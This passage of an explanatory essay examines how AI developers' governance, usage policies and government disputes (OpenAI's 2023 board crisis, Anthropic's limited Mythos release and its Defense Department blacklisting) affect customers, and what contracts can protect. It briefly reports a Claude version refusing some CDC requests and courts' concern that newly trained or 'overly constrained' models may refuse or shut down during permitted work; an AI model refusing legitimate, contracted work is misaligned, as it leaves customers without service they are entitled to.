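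Several of the people Dotan quoted sold alternatives to OpenAI, and companies had already started looking for cheaper models before the crisis. The board's action seems to have sped up a change that was coming anyway. It caused customers some worry and planning but, as far as the public record shows, no lasting interruption in service. They were lucky that the crisis ended in days, because a customer without a second supplier could have been in real trouble if the staff had left.

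### A model that most customers couldn't buy

Customers can also be refused access to a new model when nothing has gone wrong at the company. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations. A bank outside that group had no obvious legal complaint, since a contract for one model doesn't normally cover later ones. But a competitor inside the group could start finding and fixing flaws in its own software sooner.

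Nine weeks later, Anthropic released a similar model to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Most customers would hardly notice, but a security company might find the strongest model unavailable for the work it wanted to do. A customer with a legitimate reason for a risky request therefore needs to know how to get an exception, as well as when the model will be released.

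The Trust reportedly had a part in the April decision. But an AI company with an ordinary board might also have restricted the model, if only to avoid lawsuits over a cyberattack, so customers can't tell how much of the nine-week wait was due to Anthropic's governance.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, disagreed over how the department could use Claude. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That fall, the department told Anthropic to remove its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the limits but kept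 its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

Both bans had always been in the department's terms, so Anthropic hadn't added a new restriction. The department wanted to change the deal, and Anthropic refused.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27, 2026. At 3:47 p.m. that day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Under Hegseth's order, a company that sold boots to the Army could not have used Claude to write its advertisements. The Defense Department formally labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and gave its offices 180 days to remove the company's products.

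Contractors began checking where they used Claude, and many looked for ways to stop using it. One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which isn't part of the military. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and "partnerships frozen", and that some would have to redesign products they sold to the government.

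Hegseth used two laws to make the designation, and courts have ruled differently on each. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation under one law, along with the president's ban and the wider order to contractors. In August she ruled all three unlawful, finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. But on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)).

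Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full appeals court was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. For now, the surviving label blocks contractors from using Claude on defense contracts, according to an April article in MeriTalk, a government technology news site. It doesn't stop them from using Claude for unrelated work.

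The courts disagreed about how much a military customer should worry about a supplier with its own principles. The appeals court majority took seriously the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during an operation. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't see the department's requests to Claude and couldn't change or shut down a model already running on the department's systems.

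It is more reasonable to worry about the next model. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A newly trained model could likewise refuse tasks that its predecessor performed, even if the contract allows them. The department tests each model before using it, which should catch many such refusals but probably not all.

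Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, thinks Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. He objects to a supplier of critical technology that "reserves control over lawful military uses" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could buy another model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That is a good answer for a department with several suppliers, but it is less reassuring to a small contractor that has already built its product on Claude.

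### Governance, policy or government

It is easy to blame a company's unusual structure for every disruption, but the causes were different in each case.

| Case | Role of the governance structure | Decisions by the company's leaders | Government action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's dismissal | Directors could dismiss him without telling partners | The board acted quickly and explained little | None |
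| AGI clause | A nonprofit board could end a partner's rights | Both companies signed the agreement | None |
| Mythos Preview | The Trust reportedly took part | Anthropic chose who got access | None known |
| Defense Department dispute | Public benefit status made refusal easier to defend | Anthropic kept two usage limits | A federal ban, an order to contractors and two risk designations |

The governance structure mattered most in the first two cases, because in each a nonprofit board could make a decision that an ordinary company's board probably would not or could not have made. It mattered less in the defense dispute, because usage policies are common among AI suppliers, as the law firm Wiley noted in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A company whose shareholders could replace the board might have given in sooner, though nobody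 can check that.

The government's response caused most of the damage to contractors. The agreement with the department was worth at most about $100 million a year, but Anthropic feared losing "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026. Some of that difference was military business Anthropic got through other companies, so the two figures aren't perfectly comparable. But if the department had only ended its own contract, which Lin said it was free to do, a company working for the Food and Drug Administration would have had no reason to switch. Dario Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

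This distinction matters to customers because a different board wouldn't protect them from an angry government. A customer with federal contracts has to consider how its AI supplier gets along with the administration, no matter who elects the supplier's directors.

### Suppliers who are also shareholders

Anthropic's suppliers have several interests in the company. Google sells it computing power, owns 13.4% of its stock and competes with it through the Gemini models. Broadcom, which helps Google design its AI chips, told investors in December 2025 that Anthropic had ordered $21 billion of equipment. Suppliers also bought stock privately around the time of the listing, and some of their contracts affect Anthropic's access to financing.

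These ties can make Anthropic a more reliable supplier. A chip company that owns stock in a customer has a reason to accept a late payment or find extra chips during a shortage. If Google's share of Anthropic hasn't changed, it was worth about $235 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading, so Google would lose a great deal by letting Anthropic fail.

But the same ties also concentrate losses. Suppose a supplier has lent an AI company $5 billion, owns $5 billion of its stock and expects to sell it $20 billion of chips. If the company's growth stalls, the supplier may lose orders just as repayment becomes doubtful and the stock falls. It might then lend the company more to protect what it has already invested. The company would spend some of that money on the supplier's chips, which could make demand look stronger than it is.

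Google and Broadcom also have different interests. Broadcom doesn't sell a rival to Claude, and it benefits from demand for Google's chips whether Anthropic or Google wins the customer. Google may be ambivalent about a halted release at Anthropic, which would reduce Google's chip sales and the value of its Anthropic stock but give Gemini time to catch up. If chips ran short, Google would also have to choose between supplying its own models and Anthropic's.

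Anthropic's customers can't see most of the supply and financing contracts, so they can't easily judge whether a supplier would help the company through a crisis or press it to resume sales.

### What a contract can protect

Customers rarely plan for a fight over control of a supplier when they sign a contract. Alexander Kirss of the research company Gartner told Wahba in 2023 that few contracts covered the departure of a supplier's chief executive, but that customers should plan for it.

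A notice period works well for planned changes. A developer could promise six months' warning before it withdraws a model or tightens its usage policy. Customers could also ask for warning of changes in control. California's attorney general already gets 21 days' notice before the OpenAI Foundation consents to one. But OpenAI's directors kept their plan to fire Sam Altman secret in 2023, and they would have had good reason to do so even if a contract had required notice. A contract between a developer and its customer also can't bind a government. Trump gave some agencies six months to stop using Claude, while Hegseth's order to contractors took effect immediately.

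Continuity terms let a customer keep using a model after the developer stops offering it or gets into trouble. Microsoft's license through 2032 is an unusually strong example. A smaller customer might settle for a year of guaranteed service, or have a third party keep a copy of the model and release it to the customer if the developer fails. The customer would need chips and engineers to run the copy, which would soon fall behind newer models.

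Continuity can also conflict with safety, because a developer should be able to withdraw a model at once if it discovers that the model is dangerous. A contract with an exception for safety won't protect the customer when a mission guardian forces a withdrawal. Without the exception, the guardian's decision could put the company in breach of thousands of contracts, which would give managers another argument against withdrawing the model. Refunds and help with switching are probably a better compromise than a right to keep using the model.

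A second supplier protects against more kinds of trouble, including a boardroom crisis, a changed policy and a government ban on one company. This works best if the customer has already tested its software with both suppliers' models, because the two models may respond differently to the same instructions. The protection is weaker if both suppliers depend on the same cloud service or chips.

Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of a serious interruption in a given year. If the interruptions are independent, the chance of losing both that year is 0.25%. If two percentage points of each supplier's risk come from a shared cause, such as a failure at a common cloud provider, the chance of losing both rises to about 2.1%. A customer that buys Claude through Google's cloud and keeps Gemini as a backup should check how much the two services share. An industry-wide pause in releases would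 affect both suppliers, however carefully the customer chose them.

Finally, a contract can let a customer leave if control of the supplier changes. The usual trigger, a new majority owner, is poorly suited to AI companies. OpenAI replaced all but one of its directors in November 2023, but the same nonprofit controlled it before and after. Elon Musk controlled both xAI and SpaceX when xAI became part of SpaceX, so a clause that covered only changes in ultimate control might not have applied. A better clause would list specific events, such as the replacement of most directors within a month or a change in a mission guardian's powers. Even then, the right to leave is of little use to a customer that has no suitable alternative supplier.

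Exit rights could also affect who wins a fight inside the company. If OpenAI's largest customers could have canceled as soon as Altman was gone, he would have had even more leverage over the directors who dismissed him. Customers can avoid adding to a chief executive's power by making their right to cancel depend on the service. The contract could let them cancel after repeated outages, for example, or if so many engineers left that the developer could no longer maintain its models.
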